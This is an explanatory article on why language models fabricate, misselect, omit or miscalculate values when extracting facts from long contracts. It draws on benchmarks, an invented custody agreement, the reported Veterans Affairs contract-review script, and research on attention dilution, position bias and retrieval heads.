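# How language models invent dates, miss parties and miscalculate terms when extracting facts from long documents

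## Extracting facts from a long document: the task and its four kinds of error

Information extraction means finding particular values in a document, such as the parties to a contract, the date it took effect or the amount of a loan, and returning them in a fixed form. For a long time clerks, analysts and junior lawyers did this work by reading the document and typing the values into a database. Companies increasingly give the work to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

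Extraction is narrower than most of what people ask of these models. A model answering a question from memory relies on what it learned in training, and a model writing a summary chooses what to include. In extraction, the user decides beforehand which values to find, and whether each answer is right depends only on the document.

The user's list is a schema, a set of fields that each have a name, a type (text, number, date or list) and a short description of what belongs there. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a company that sells extraction software, defines the task as a function that takes a document and a schema and returns structured data, along with the place in the document that supports each value. If the document doesn't contain a value for a field, the correct output is null, an explicit statement that there is no value to give.

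*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) provides a widely used set of fields for contracts. Law students and lawyers marked passages in 510 commercial contracts under 41 categories, including the parties, the agreement date, the effective date, the expiration date of the initial term, the renewal term and the notice period for stopping a renewal.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. OpenAI estimates that a token of English is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The ratio depends on the model. Anthropic equates a million tokens with about 555,000 words on its current models and about 750,000 on earlier ones. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, both the input and the answer count towards it.

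Contracts could once exceed this limit. *LAW* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from JPMorgan, covers agreements between investment funds and the banks that hold their assets. These agreements varied widely in length and averaged about 27,000 tokens, but the model used, gpt-3.5-turbo, could take only 16,000. Anthropic's newest models have a window of a million tokens, and an average agreement of this kind fills only a few per cent of it.

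Extraction errors depend on how a model writes as well as on how much it can read. GovTech Singapore's *Tokens* explains that a model learns statistical relationships between tokens and produces the next token in a sequence. It has no database of the contract's dates to copy from. To give a date, it writes the day, then the month, then the year, each time choosing a likely continuation of everything in its context window. When the contract has one clear date, the right continuation is usually far more likely than any other, but this process doesn't guarantee that the finished date appears in the document.

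Software can limit the form of the answer. With OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a developer supplies a schema that the model's output has to match, so every required field is present and every value has the right type. In one of the guide's examples, a sentence about two people going to a science fair on Friday is turned into fields for the event, the date and the participants. The schema doesn't guarantee that the values are correct, so a correctly formatted date can still be wrong.

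### An invented custody agreement

The following contract is an invented custody agreement, under which a bank holds securities and cash for investment funds. It is much shorter than a real one.

> **Custody Agreement**
>
> The parties sign this Agreement on 12 March 2019. They are Northmere Bank (the "Custodian"), Halden Investment Trust, and each fund in Schedule A.
>
> 1\. *Effective date.* This Agreement takes effect on 1 April 2019.
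>
> 2\. *Term.* The initial term is three years from the effective date.
>
> 3\. *Renewal.* This Agreement renews at the end of the term unless a party gives at least 60 days' written notice of non-renewal.
>
> [Clauses on fees, instructions, liability and other matters]
>
> *Schedule A.* Halden Bond Fund; Halden Equity Fund; Halden Reserve Fund.
>
> **Amendment No. 1, dated 14 February 2022**
>
> This Amendment extends the term of the Agreement by eighteen months and changes nothing else.

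The awkward features also occur in real filings. In those that Watson and colleagues collected, a contract can have different dates for when it was signed, when the current version takes effect and when the original took effect. Amendments are often in separate documents (one of their examples is a thirteenth amendment), and so are some of the lists of funds that an agreement covers.

### The four errors

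*Fabrication* is giving a value for something the document neither states nor implies. Clause 3 provides for renewal but doesn't give the length of the renewed term. If the schema has a field for that length, the correct answer is null. A model that returns "one year" has fabricated the length, even if one-year renewals are common in other contracts.

*Wrong selection* is giving a value that is in the document but belongs to another field, party or event. For example, a model might give 14 February 2022 as the effective date of the agreement when it is the date of the amendment.

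*Omission* is failing to return a value that the document contains. The agreement has five parties, two in its opening lines and three in the schedule at the back. A model that returns only Northmere Bank and Halden Investment Trust omits the other three, even though both of its answers are correct.

A *derivation error* is a wrong result for a value that has to be worked out from several stated facts. For example, the agreement does not state when its extended term ends. A model that returns 14 August 2023 has counted the eighteen months from the date of the amendment instead of the date the extension began. In the study by Watson and colleagues, the unaided gpt-3.5-turbo made this kind of error in nearly every case, finding the right termination dates only 2.5 per cent of the time.

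Some answers are borderline. If the model gives 12 March 2019, the date of signature, as the effective date, this is a wrong selection by the definitions above, because the date is in the document but belongs to a different field. A reviewer who only searched the contract for "12 March 2019" would find it and might accept the answer. If the contract had no clause 1, the right answer would be less clear. Many agreements take effect when the parties sign them, so one reader would accept the signing date as implied by the document, while another would want null because the document names no effective date. Only the schema's description of the field can settle which answer is correct, and a bare label such as "effective date" leaves the question open.

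One error can also cause another. If a model overlooks the amendment and calculates the end of the term from clause 2 alone, the field contains a derivation error caused by the omission, even though the arithmetic may be correct.

Other researchers classify these errors differently. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark from the one of the same name above, distinguishes omission, hallucination and "accuracy" errors, as well as outputs that are malformed as a whole. Its scoring also separates an explicit null from a missing field. Its accuracy errors include both wrong selections and derivation errors. These two are worth separating because a better search of the document could help with wrong selections but would not fix a miscalculation.

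"Hallucination" has no settled definition. Broadly, it means any stated value that the document does not support, including fabrications, wrong selections and derivation errors. Ferguson and colleagues use the term only when a model gives a value but the correct answer is null.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose a model fills 100 fields across a batch of contracts. The documents give a value for 60 of the fields and none for the other 40. The results, again invented, are these:

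| | Document gives a value (60) | Document gives no value (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Model returns a value | 54 true positives (TP), 48 of them with the correct value | 10 false positives (FP) |
| Model returns null | 6 false negatives (FN) | 30 true negatives (TN) |

Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026), in *LegalHalluLens*, use two rates built on such a table. The false acceptance rate is the share of empty fields that the model fills anyway:

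FP / (FP + TN) = 10 / (10 + 30) = 25%

The false rejection rate is the share of values in the documents for which the model returns nothing:

FN / (FN + TP) = 6 / (6 + 54) = 10%

The first tracks fabrication and the second tracks omission, but neither counts the six fields where the document had a value and the model returned a different one. In this scheme, a true positive means only that the document contained a value and the model reported one. True positives therefore include wrong selections and derivation errors, which can be found only by comparing the values themselves.

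Precision and recall show these errors, provided only correct values count as successes. Precision is the share of returned values that are correct, here 48 out of 64, or 75 per cent. Recall is the share of the values in the documents that the model returned correctly, here 48 out of 60, or 80 per cent. For the party list, the model returned only two of the five names, both correctly, so precision is 100 per cent and recall is 40 per cent.

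Both figures depend on what counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues convert dates to a standard format and require an exact match. Hendrycks and colleagues, whose task is to highlight passages for a lawyer to read, accept a passage if the words it shares with the expert's passage make up at least half of all the different words in the two. That rule is sensible for clauses but would be far too lenient for bare dates. "12 March 2019" and "14 March 2019" would match, because they share two of their four different words.

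When a system may decline to answer, its coverage should be reported alongside its accuracy on the questions it answers. Coverage is the share of questions answered, here 64 out of 100. Accuracy on those answers is 75 per cent, which in this example equals the precision. A more cautious setting might return only 40 values, 36 of them correct. Accuracy on answered questions would rise to 90 per cent, but coverage would fall to 40 per cent, and the system would return 36 of the 60 values in the documents, down from 48. A perfect system would answer only 60 of the 100 questions, because the other 40 fields are properly null.

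Published results can mislead in the same way. Ferguson and colleagues gave six models 35 documents each. GPT-5 produced usable output for only 13, and on those it had the highest accuracy of the six, 80.4 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash produced usable output for 25, with an accuracy of 74.7 per cent. Counted over every field in all 35 documents, GPT-5 got 4.0 per cent right and Gemini 3 Flash 6.9 per cent. (Both totals are low mainly because every model failed on one schema, for company financial reports, which had 369 fields.) GPT-5's other 22 responses were empty. This was a failure rather than caution, but it affects the figures in the same way. Ten of its 13 usable outputs were for credit agreements, the easiest group in the set, and the researchers attributed its apparent lead to that.

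### What a single error rate hides

The model in the table made 22 errors: 10 fabrications, 6 omissions and 6 wrong values. A second model with 2 fabrications, 14 omissions and 6 wrong values would have the same error rate of 22 per cent, but its false acceptance rate would be 5 per cent instead of 25, and its false rejection rate would be 23 per cent instead of 10. Someone who checks every returned value against the contract will catch the first model's fabrications but not the second model's omissions, because an omitted fact has no returned value to check.

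Yadav and Gurugubelli found such contrasts among four models, all since superseded, that they tested on the 510 CUAD contracts. Gemini 3 Flash correctly judged whether a type of clause was present 85.6 per cent of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B did so 89.0 per cent of the time. Gemini reported 19.1 per cent of the absent clauses as present and missed 4.5 per cent of those that were there, compared with 7.7 and 18.0 per cent for Llama. Despite its higher overall accuracy, Llama missed 52.8 per cent of the clauses with numerical terms, such as caps on liability.

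They also looked at what the models wrote about the clauses they did find. Two models had almost identical "hallucination" rates, 51.8 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 52.1 per cent for Qwen3-32B. Another language model judged the answers, without a check against human experts, and marked an answer as contradicted if even one exception or condition differed from the lawyers' annotation, so these rates do not mean that half the answers were made up. Most of the contradictions, 62 to 71 per cent depending on the model, concerned the scope of a clause and leaned towards neither dropping nor adding conditions. In the rest, Qwen mostly dropped conditions that were in the contract, while GPT-5.2 mostly added conditions that were not.

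The average also mixes easy fields with hard ones. The four models did best on clauses about dates and periods, including the effective date, the expiration date and the renewal term, but 29 to 35 per cent of those they found were still wrong by this strict standard. For obligations and numerical terms, the error rates were about 65 to 74 per cent.

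## Text the model never receives: cutting, splitting and faulty conversion

Some extraction errors begin before the model reads anything. When a document exceeds the context window, or a smaller limit the developer has set, the software can't give the model the whole text at once. It may cut off the end, have the model read the document in pieces and merge the answers, or use summaries. It may also use retrieval, which passes on only the passages that seem relevant to each question.

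### Cutting off the end

The simplest method, truncation, keeps the text up to the limit and discards the rest. If the cut in the invented custody agreement falls just after clause 3, the model receives the signing date, the effective date, the three-year term and the renewal clause, but not Schedule A or Amendment No. 1.

From this text, the model can name only two of the five parties, Northmere Bank and Halden Investment Trust. It calculates the end of the term by adding three years to 1 April 2019, which gives a date in the spring of 2022, but the eighteen-month extension moves the true date to the autumn of 2023. Both answers fit the text the model received, so a reviewer who checked them against that text would find nothing wrong.

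The missing schedule is easier to notice than the missing amendment. The opening lines mention "each fund in Schedule A", so a careful model can report that it doesn't have the schedule. Nothing before the cut mentions the amendment, because the parties wrote it almost three years later. Even a perfect reader of the cut text would therefore get the end date wrong. The software could catch the problem by comparing the document's length with the length of the text it passes to the model.

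Truncating the end of a document works badly for contracts, because their schedules and amendments tend to be at the back. Some chat software instead drops the oldest text first, so a contract pasted at the start of a long conversation loses its opening lines, where the parties and defined terms usually are.

### The Veterans Affairs contract review

In March 2025 the software engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a script that used OpenAI models to review contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to veterans. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, and had no experience in government or health care. An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and he finished the first version of the script on his second day. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code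 and some of its results and reported on them that June.

The script first had the model extract details from each contract. The part of the prompt reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* lists ten fields, three of which are amounts of money: the total value, the value for the 2025 financial year and the remaining obligations. The model then judged whether the contract was "munchable", the script's word for a contract the department could cancel.

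In both steps the model received only the first 10,000 characters. ProPublica equates this with about 2,500 words, but OpenAI estimates four characters to a token, which makes it about 2,500 tokens, or fewer than 1,900 words. The custody agreements in the JPMorgan study averaged more than ten times that length. The limit puzzled experts ProPublica consulted, because OpenAI had models that could take over 50 times as much. Lavingia said he had to use an older model the department had already contracted for.

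The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica traced wrong amounts to faults other than the cut. Sometimes the script supplied an outdated version of a contract with a misleadingly large amount in it, which the model may have read correctly. At other times the model took an irrelevant number from the page. ProPublica does not say which fault produced the $34 million figure, or whether the right amounts were in the text that was cut. The same figure on so many contracts suggests a common source, perhaps a passage that the contracts shared or a number that the model made up repeatedly. There was no need to extract the amounts at all, because public databases such as USASpending already listed them.

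The model sometimes returned "not found" instead of a value. For one contract it did so in every field, and the second step still marked the contract as munchable. The explanation in the output was that there was no evidence of direct clinical support and that the contract was assumed to be for administrative services. The contract actually paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. "Not found" may have been the right answer for the text the model had, but the second step treated missing information as a reason to cancel. A contract's number and vendor are usually on its first page, so "not found" in every field may mean that the script failed to read the file.

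The experts also blamed the older general-purpose models and the instructions. The prompt left terms such as "core medical/benefits" undefined, and it included the rules for cancelling contracts even in the first step, when the model only had to extract details. These other faults make it impossible to tell how many errors came from the cut alone. The cut's effect on the second step is easier to see, because the first few pages of a contract contain little about what the work involves or whether the price is reasonable.

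Lavingia acknowledged the mistakes. He said department staff later corrected the wrong amounts and no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The department defended the review and said its employees checked each decision several times. The script marked more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, though this doesn't prove that the script was the reason.

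A week after the articles appeared, two members of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, including the use of AI. The inspector general reported in September 2026. Of 2,210 contract actions under review, the department had terminated 435, worth about $1.1 billion (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year Totaling $1.1 Billion*).

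The inspector general also found that the department had told Congress that one contract action was worth more than $21 billion, when it was worth just over $74 million. Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026) attributes the error to a department dashboard that miscalculated values and to officials who did not know contracting terms. It also reports that in February 2025, before Lavingia arrived, officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions, which is a reason to be cautious about human review as a safeguard.

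### Splitting the document and merging the answers

Software can avoid discarding text by dividing the document into pieces. The model fills in the same schema for each piece, and the software merges the results. Every word reaches the model, but never all at once. With the custody agreement in four pieces, careful readings would give these answers:

| Piece | Parties | Effective date | End of term |
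|---|---|---|---|
| Opening lines and clause 1 | Northmere Bank, Halden Investment Trust | 1 April 2019 | null |
| Clauses 2 and 3 | null | null | null |
| Schedule A | Three Halden funds | null | null |
| Amendment No. 1 | null | null | null |

Joining the two lists of parties gives all five, but the end of the term is lost. Clause 2 counts three years from an effective date in another piece, and the amendment adds eighteen months to a term it doesn't describe. Each null in the last column is correct for its piece, but the merged answer is wrong because the whole document determines the date.

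A model that reads less carefully may return 14 February 2022 as the effective date because it is the only date in the fourth piece. The software then has two candidate dates. Keeping the first gives the right answer here but would fail for an amendment that did change the effective date, while keeping the latest gives the wrong answer here. The merged party list may also include Northmere Bank twice under different names if a later piece refers only to "the Custodian".

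Developers often let neighbouring pieces overlap, so that a sentence or clause at the boundary appears whole in at least one. This could bring clauses 1 and 2 together but would not help with an amendment many pages later. A better plan is to collect the facts stated in each piece, such as the three years and the eighteen months, and combine them afterwards, but the developer then has to know in advance which facts each answer depends on.

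Splitting also gives the model more chances to fabricate. The agreement doesn't state the length of a renewed term, so the right answer is null in every piece. Suppose the model wrongly fills the field in 2 per cent of readings, and each reading is independent of the others. For a document in 20 pieces, the chance of at least one invented value is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The software could accept only values that turn up in two or more pieces. That would remove many invented values, but also many true ones, because a contract may state a fact only once.

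### Summarising in stages

In a staged summary, the model summarises each piece, then summarises the summaries until the result fits. It extracts the values from the final summary, which for the custody agreement might read: "Northmere Bank provides custody services to Halden Investment Trust and three related funds under a three-year agreement from 2019, which the parties later extended."

This sentence is true, and it records that the agreement was extended, which truncation had lost. But it omits the fund names, the exact effective date and the length of the extension. Summaries tend to keep the gist of a document and leave out details that a schema often requires. Telling the model in advance which fields matter reduces the loss, but doesn't help with questions that come up after the summary is finished.

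Later stages also cannot correct a mistake in the first summary, such as giving the signing date as the start date, because they no longer have the contract. One variant passes a running summary along with each new piece, so that the model can apply the amendment when it reaches that piece. This works only if the summary still contains the effective date and the original term.

### Faulty conversion

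Even a short document can reach the model incomplete or altered. A scanned contract is a picture, so software has to convert it to text, and one misread digit can change a year. If an upload fails or the conversion produces nothing, the model may receive the questions without the contract. It should then return null for every field, but it may invent values instead.

Office files also need conversion. A Word file is a package of separate parts, with the main text in one and the headers, footers and footnotes in others. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten widely used converters for Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Every one either left out something a person would see on the page or included something a person would not.

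Two of the six Word converters dropped headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. If the custody agreement listed its funds in a text box, the model would again return two parties instead of five. In a sample of 1,000 real Word documents, 56 per cent had text in a footer, 13 per cent had footnotes and 12 per cent had text boxes. Losing a footer is often harmless, but a footnote can contain an exception that changes a clause's meaning.

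An Excel spreadsheet can store 1,000,000 but display 1,000, a common way of showing figures in thousands. Six of the seven Excel converters passed on the stored number. If the column is headed "in thousands", a model could multiply that number by 1,000 and report a billion. About 7 per cent of the real spreadsheets in Li's sample displayed at least one value that differed materially from the stored one.

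Li then tested whether models could recover from such faults. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 answered a question about each of four documents, ten times from faulty converted text and ten times from clean text. All three models repeated the error in every trial with the faulty text and answered correctly in every trial with the clean text. In one case the conversion had dropped a maximum pressure of 80 psi from a manual, and the models answered that the manual did not include one. In another it had inflated the total in a spreadsheet. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the total against the individual items, but the conversion had inflated those too, so the sum matched.

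Li designed the documents to trigger these faults, so the trials don't measure how often ordinary files mislead a model. But the pressure example does show a limit of abstention, because a careful model gives the same answer whether a document omits a fact or a converter has removed it.

### What larger context windows have changed

As of late 2026, few single contracts are too long for the leading models, some of which have context windows of a million tokens. A developer repeating the Veterans Affairs review with such a model would have no technical reason to cut contracts off at 10,000 characters. They might still do so to save money, since providers generally charge by the token, or because nobody has changed an old setting.

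Large collections still don't fit in a model's input. The Department of Veterans Affairs put its total at 76,000 contracts. Software can process them one at a time, but a model given only the original agreement misses an amendment stored in a separate file, just as it would if the amendment had been cut from the text.

A larger context window does not fix a faulty conversion. When Li tested finished products with the documents, the error rate varied widely with how the file reached the model. Claude's chat assistant gave the wrong reading in 80 per cent of trials, compared with 24 per cent for Claude Code, a programming tool that can open the parts of a file itself. In Notion, an application for working with documents, two models that relied on the converted text were wrong in every trial. Grok 4.6, which also used an image of the page, was never wrong.

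Reading page images costs roughly a hundred times as much as converting the text, which helps explain why conversion remains the usual method. Li's cheaper alternative, a converter called Prism, follows Office's rules for what appears on the page. It converts most Word and Excel files in about half a millisecond, and the three models answered correctly in every trial when given its output. Prism does not yet handle text in Excel charts, and it falls back on page images, which take about 12 seconds per document, when the position of a text box is unclear.

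## Why accuracy falls as the text gets longer

A model can receive an entire document within its context window and still give wrong answers about it. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a million-token window that holds about 1,500 A4 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a profile by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis. Accuracy can start to fall long before such a window is full.

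Researchers have traced the fall in accuracy to the position of the relevant passage, similar passages elsewhere in the text, and length itself. All three affect attention, the calculation a model uses to bring information from one part of a text to another.

### How attention works

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which transfer information between tokens. When the model is about to write a token, each head calculates a score for every token in the context, including the document, the question and whatever the model has already written. A higher score means a closer match to what that head responds to at that point.

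The head converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, wᵢ is its weight, n is the number of tokens, and exp(s) is the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power s. The weights are all positive and add up to one. The head then multiplies its information about each token by that token's weight and adds up the results.

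Because the weights add up to one, every extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose a head has to pick out the effective date in a contract. For simplicity, let the date be a single token with a score of 6, and let every other token have a score of 0. Since exp(6) is about 403 and exp(0) is 1, the date's weight among 1,000 other tokens is

403 / (403 + 1,000) ≈ 29%

| Other tokens | Weight on the date | Weight on everything else |
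|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 3.9% | 96.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.4% | 99.6% |

In every row, the date gets 403 times as much attention as each of the other tokens, but there are so many of them that together they get far more than the date does, an effect called attention dilution.

A model can counteract dilution by giving the relevant token a higher score. An increase of about 2.3 makes up for ten times as much irrelevant text, so a date with a score of 8.3 would again have 80 per cent of the weight among 1,000 other tokens. Training on long texts can teach a model to do this. A real model also combines many heads over many layers, so the example shows why longer texts are harder, but not how much accuracy a particular model will lose.

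### Position in the text

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues tested how the position of relevant information in a long input affects models' performance. According to *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026), models did best when the information was at the beginning or the end and significantly worse when it was in the middle. This effect, which became known as "lost in the middle", would make models less accurate on a notice period halfway through a contract than on the opening lines or the last amendment.

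Accuracy falls partly because models give more attention to tokens at the beginning and end of a text, regardless of their meaning. Researchers call the first few tokens "attention sinks" because they absorb attention even when they are unimportant. An attention head's weights must add up to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, and the surplus tends to go to these tokens.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that the weakness in the middle of a text exists before training begins. In these models, each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The opening can therefore influence the answer through all the tokens that follow it, and the final tokens can influence it directly, but the middle has neither advantage. During the first 100 steps of training, the dip in the middle grew deeper relative to the end. The paper calls the effect a "structural inevitability",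 but its mathematics describes models at the start of training, so it leaves open whether training that emphasises the middle of long texts could remove the dip.

Trained models vary more than this theory might suggest. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews research which found that some models give more weight to the beginning of a text and others to the end, and that the pattern changes with the text's length and the task. One of the studies it covers found that position made little difference in practical retrieval systems, because a bad position reduces the influence of misleading passages as much as that of useful ones.

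Newer models also have smaller gaps in some conditions. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested four recent Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.1 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, on problems placed at different points in filler text. When the filler included solutions and the input was 64,000 tokens long, three of the four had accuracy in the middle within 6 percentage points of their accuracy at the end. At 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, all four were within 16 points, a smaller gap than in the worst affected older models.

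### Similar but irrelevant passages

The same four models still did worse in the middle when the filler consisted only of questions. The failures were worst when a longer input contained dense, structured filler, and neither the type of filler nor the length of the input was enough on its own to predict them. One likely reason is that an unanswered question looks more like the problem the model has to solve than a worked solution does.

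The softmax formula shows how much harm similar text could do. In the example with 100 other tokens, the effective date has 80 per cent of the weight. Now add ten other dates, each with a score of 5. Since exp(5) is about 148, the weight on the effective date becomes

403 / (403 + 10 × 148 + 100) ≈ 20%

Each of the extra dates takes as much weight as 148 unrelated tokens. The model has to use the surrounding words to tell the right date from the wrong ones, because raising the score of everything that looks like a date would raise the scores of the wrong dates too.

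Contracts contain many details that are easy to confuse. In the invented custody agreement, the signing, effective and amendment dates have the same form and appear near similar words. A long filing may contain dozens of dates, so it is usually a harder test than a document of the same length padded with unrelated prose.

### The effect of length alone

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether longer input lowers accuracy even when a model can find everything it needs. The researchers split short problems into evidence and a question, then inserted filler between the two. The evidence stayed in one piece at the start of the input, where models find it most easily.

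The four tasks were adding three of 50 listed numbers, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming. The five models, all since superseded, were the small open models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 and the larger commercial models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude (the paper gives its version as both 3.5 and 3.7).

The researchers checked that Llama and Mistral could find the evidence by asking them, in a separate run, to recite the evidence and the question word for word. Any difference counted as a failure. On multiple-choice questions with 30,000 tokens of essays added as filler, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 problems perfectly, as many as without filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2 to 39.0 per cent.

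The paper reports that performance fell by 13.9 to 85 per cent overall, but these figures are percentage points, and both come from the two small models. The largest fall was in Llama's accuracy on addition, from 96 to 11 per cent. Llama's retrieval on that task also got slightly worse, with exact recitation dropping from 100 to 83 per cent, but this drop is much too small to explain the lost accuracy.

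The essays could have distracted the models, so the researchers tried blank spaces instead. In one example, the input stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, a model repeated these facts and worked out that x2 is 100. It then wrote that it couldn't calculate x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

Two further controls tested the effects of distance and distraction. In one, the spaces came before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question. In the other, the researchers masked the filler, which made its attention weights zero, but left the evidence as far from the question as before. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler:

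| Model and task | Essays in between | Spaces in between | Evidence next to question | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, addition | 85.0 | 48.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, mathematics | 12.3 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 24.2 | 20.2 | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Llama, programming | 47.6 | 31.7 | 18.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral, addition | 66.0 | 28.0 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral, mathematics | 34.2 | 30.0 | 7.9 | 15.1 |
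| Mistral, multiple choice | 20.3 | 14.0 | 10.1 | 11.8 |
| Mistral, programming | 34.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 | 7.9 |

Adding essays lowered accuracy more than adding spaces in every row, so meaningful text distracts a model even when it is irrelevant to the question. Putting the evidence next to the question reduced the loss in seven of the eight rows, often by a lot, but never eliminated it.

The effect of masked filler is harder to explain, because the filler gets zero attention weight and so cannot dilute attention. Yet Llama did worse with it than with spaces on all four tasks. Du and colleagues suggest that training gives models a positional bias, so they handle some distances between tokens worse than others. Some of the loss may also come from the strangeness of the input, since real inputs would hardly ever place a question 30,000 positions from its evidence with nothing readable in between.

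Each control also leaves one possible cause in place. Masking preserves the distance, while moving the evidence leaves thousands of spaces that can still take some attention. The researchers did not combine the two controls, so the effect they attribute to length may come partly from distance and partly from diluted attention. The distinction makes little practical difference when extracting facts from a contract, since real documents have both problems.

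The commercial models lost much less accuracy as the text got longer. The researchers tested them only with spaces and did not measure their recitation, because the models sometimes refused to recite long inputs. GPT-4o and Gemini added the numbers perfectly at every length. On the other tasks, most losses were under 10 points, and Gemini's accuracy in mathematics improved.

The main exception was Claude on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell by 67.6 points to 14.6 per cent. Random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so many of its responses were probably missing or in the wrong form. The low score is still a failure, but it isn't good evidence that Claude could no longer work out the answers.

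Copying held up better than calculation as the inputs got longer. The small models could often repeat evidence that they then failed to use. The custody agreements in the JPMorgan study were on average nearly as long as the longest inputs here. At that length, a similar model might quote the three-year term and the eighteen-month extension correctly but still give the wrong end date.

### Reciting the evidence first

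If a model can still copy from a long text, it can extract the relevant passages and answer from those alone. Du and colleagues first asked the model to recite the passages relevant to the question. They then asked for the answer in a new prompt that contained the recited text and the question, but not the original document. For the custody agreement, the new prompt would contain the effective date, the clause on the initial term and the amendment.

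The method raised Mistral's accuracy in mathematics from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent with 26,250 tokens of essays as filler. A few points of the gain may have nothing to do with length, because the method also raised accuracy from 70.6 to 76.2 per cent with no filler.

The method helped GPT-4o less, though GPT-4o had also lost less accuracy to begin with. The researchers tested the model on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. On the harder task, the method raised accuracy from 68.4 to 72.4 per cent at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2 to 65.4 per cent at 128,000. On the easier task, it made no difference at 128,000 tokens.

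The new prompt has to be separate from the old one to shorten the input. If the model recites the passages and answers in the same response, the whole document is still in its context, though reciting them may help by putting the evidence close to the answer.

Recitation works only if the model finds every passage it needs. If it overlooks the amendment, the second prompt contains an agreement that looks complete but is outdated, much as if the software had cut off the end. The RULER results exclude the small models because these models failed to find the right passages, which made their answers worse than with the full text.

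### Attention heads that copy from the text

Studies of individual attention heads partially explain why models give values that appear nowhere in a document. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024), Wu and colleagues identified heads that copy text from the input into the answer. They called these retrieval heads, although the heads work within the text the model has received and do not select passages for it. When the model writes a year that is in the contract, a retrieval head puts much of its weight on the place where that year occurs. Retrieval heads typically make up less than 5 per cent of a model's attention heads, according to *DySCO* (2026).

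To find them, researchers insert a short fact, the "needle", into a long unrelated text and ask the model about it. They then calculate a retrieval score for each head:

retrieval score = number of needle tokens the head copies / number of tokens in the needle

An attention head that copies eight tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.8. *DeCoRe* (2024) explains that the needle must be unique and unrelated to the rest of the text, so that a correct answer has to come from the input and not from the model's training.

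When Wu and colleagues switched off the retrieval heads, models could no longer find the fact planted in the text and made up answers instead. Switching off randomly chosen other heads did little harm. Models without their retrieval heads could still write fluent, plausible text. If a model doesn't retrieve a contract's date, the most likely continuation may be a date that is common in other contracts.

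Other researchers have used retrieval heads to reduce errors. *DeCoRe* compares a model's predictions with and without these heads, and favours tokens that depend on them. *DySCO* uses such heads to identify relevant tokens as the model writes, then counteracts dilution by increasing the attention those tokens receive. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so customers who use a commercial model over the internet cannot apply them.

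The activity of these heads doesn't explain all extraction errors, although Wu and colleagues say it explains why a model is faithful to its input or hallucinates. A head that copies the amendment's date into the field for the effective date has copied correctly but selected the wrong date. The end of the extended term is not written anywhere in the custody agreement, so no head could copy it. The disabling experiments show that loss of copying can cause fabrication, but not how often this happens in an undamaged model.

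The test for finding the heads counts only exact copying, so it may miss heads that find text by its meaning, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. Heads chosen this way also carry over poorly from one subject to another. The paper instead selects heads by how much attention they direct from a question to the relevant passages in realistic tasks. Matching by meaning matters for contracts, where a question about "non-renewal" may be answered by a clause that refers only to "termination at the end of the term".

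### Long-context scores in late 2026

The strongest models can now find and copy a particular passage from very long texts almost without error. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the response to one of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent with eight such requests in 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Between 512,000 and a million tokens it scored 96.3 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the long-standing problems with long inputs.

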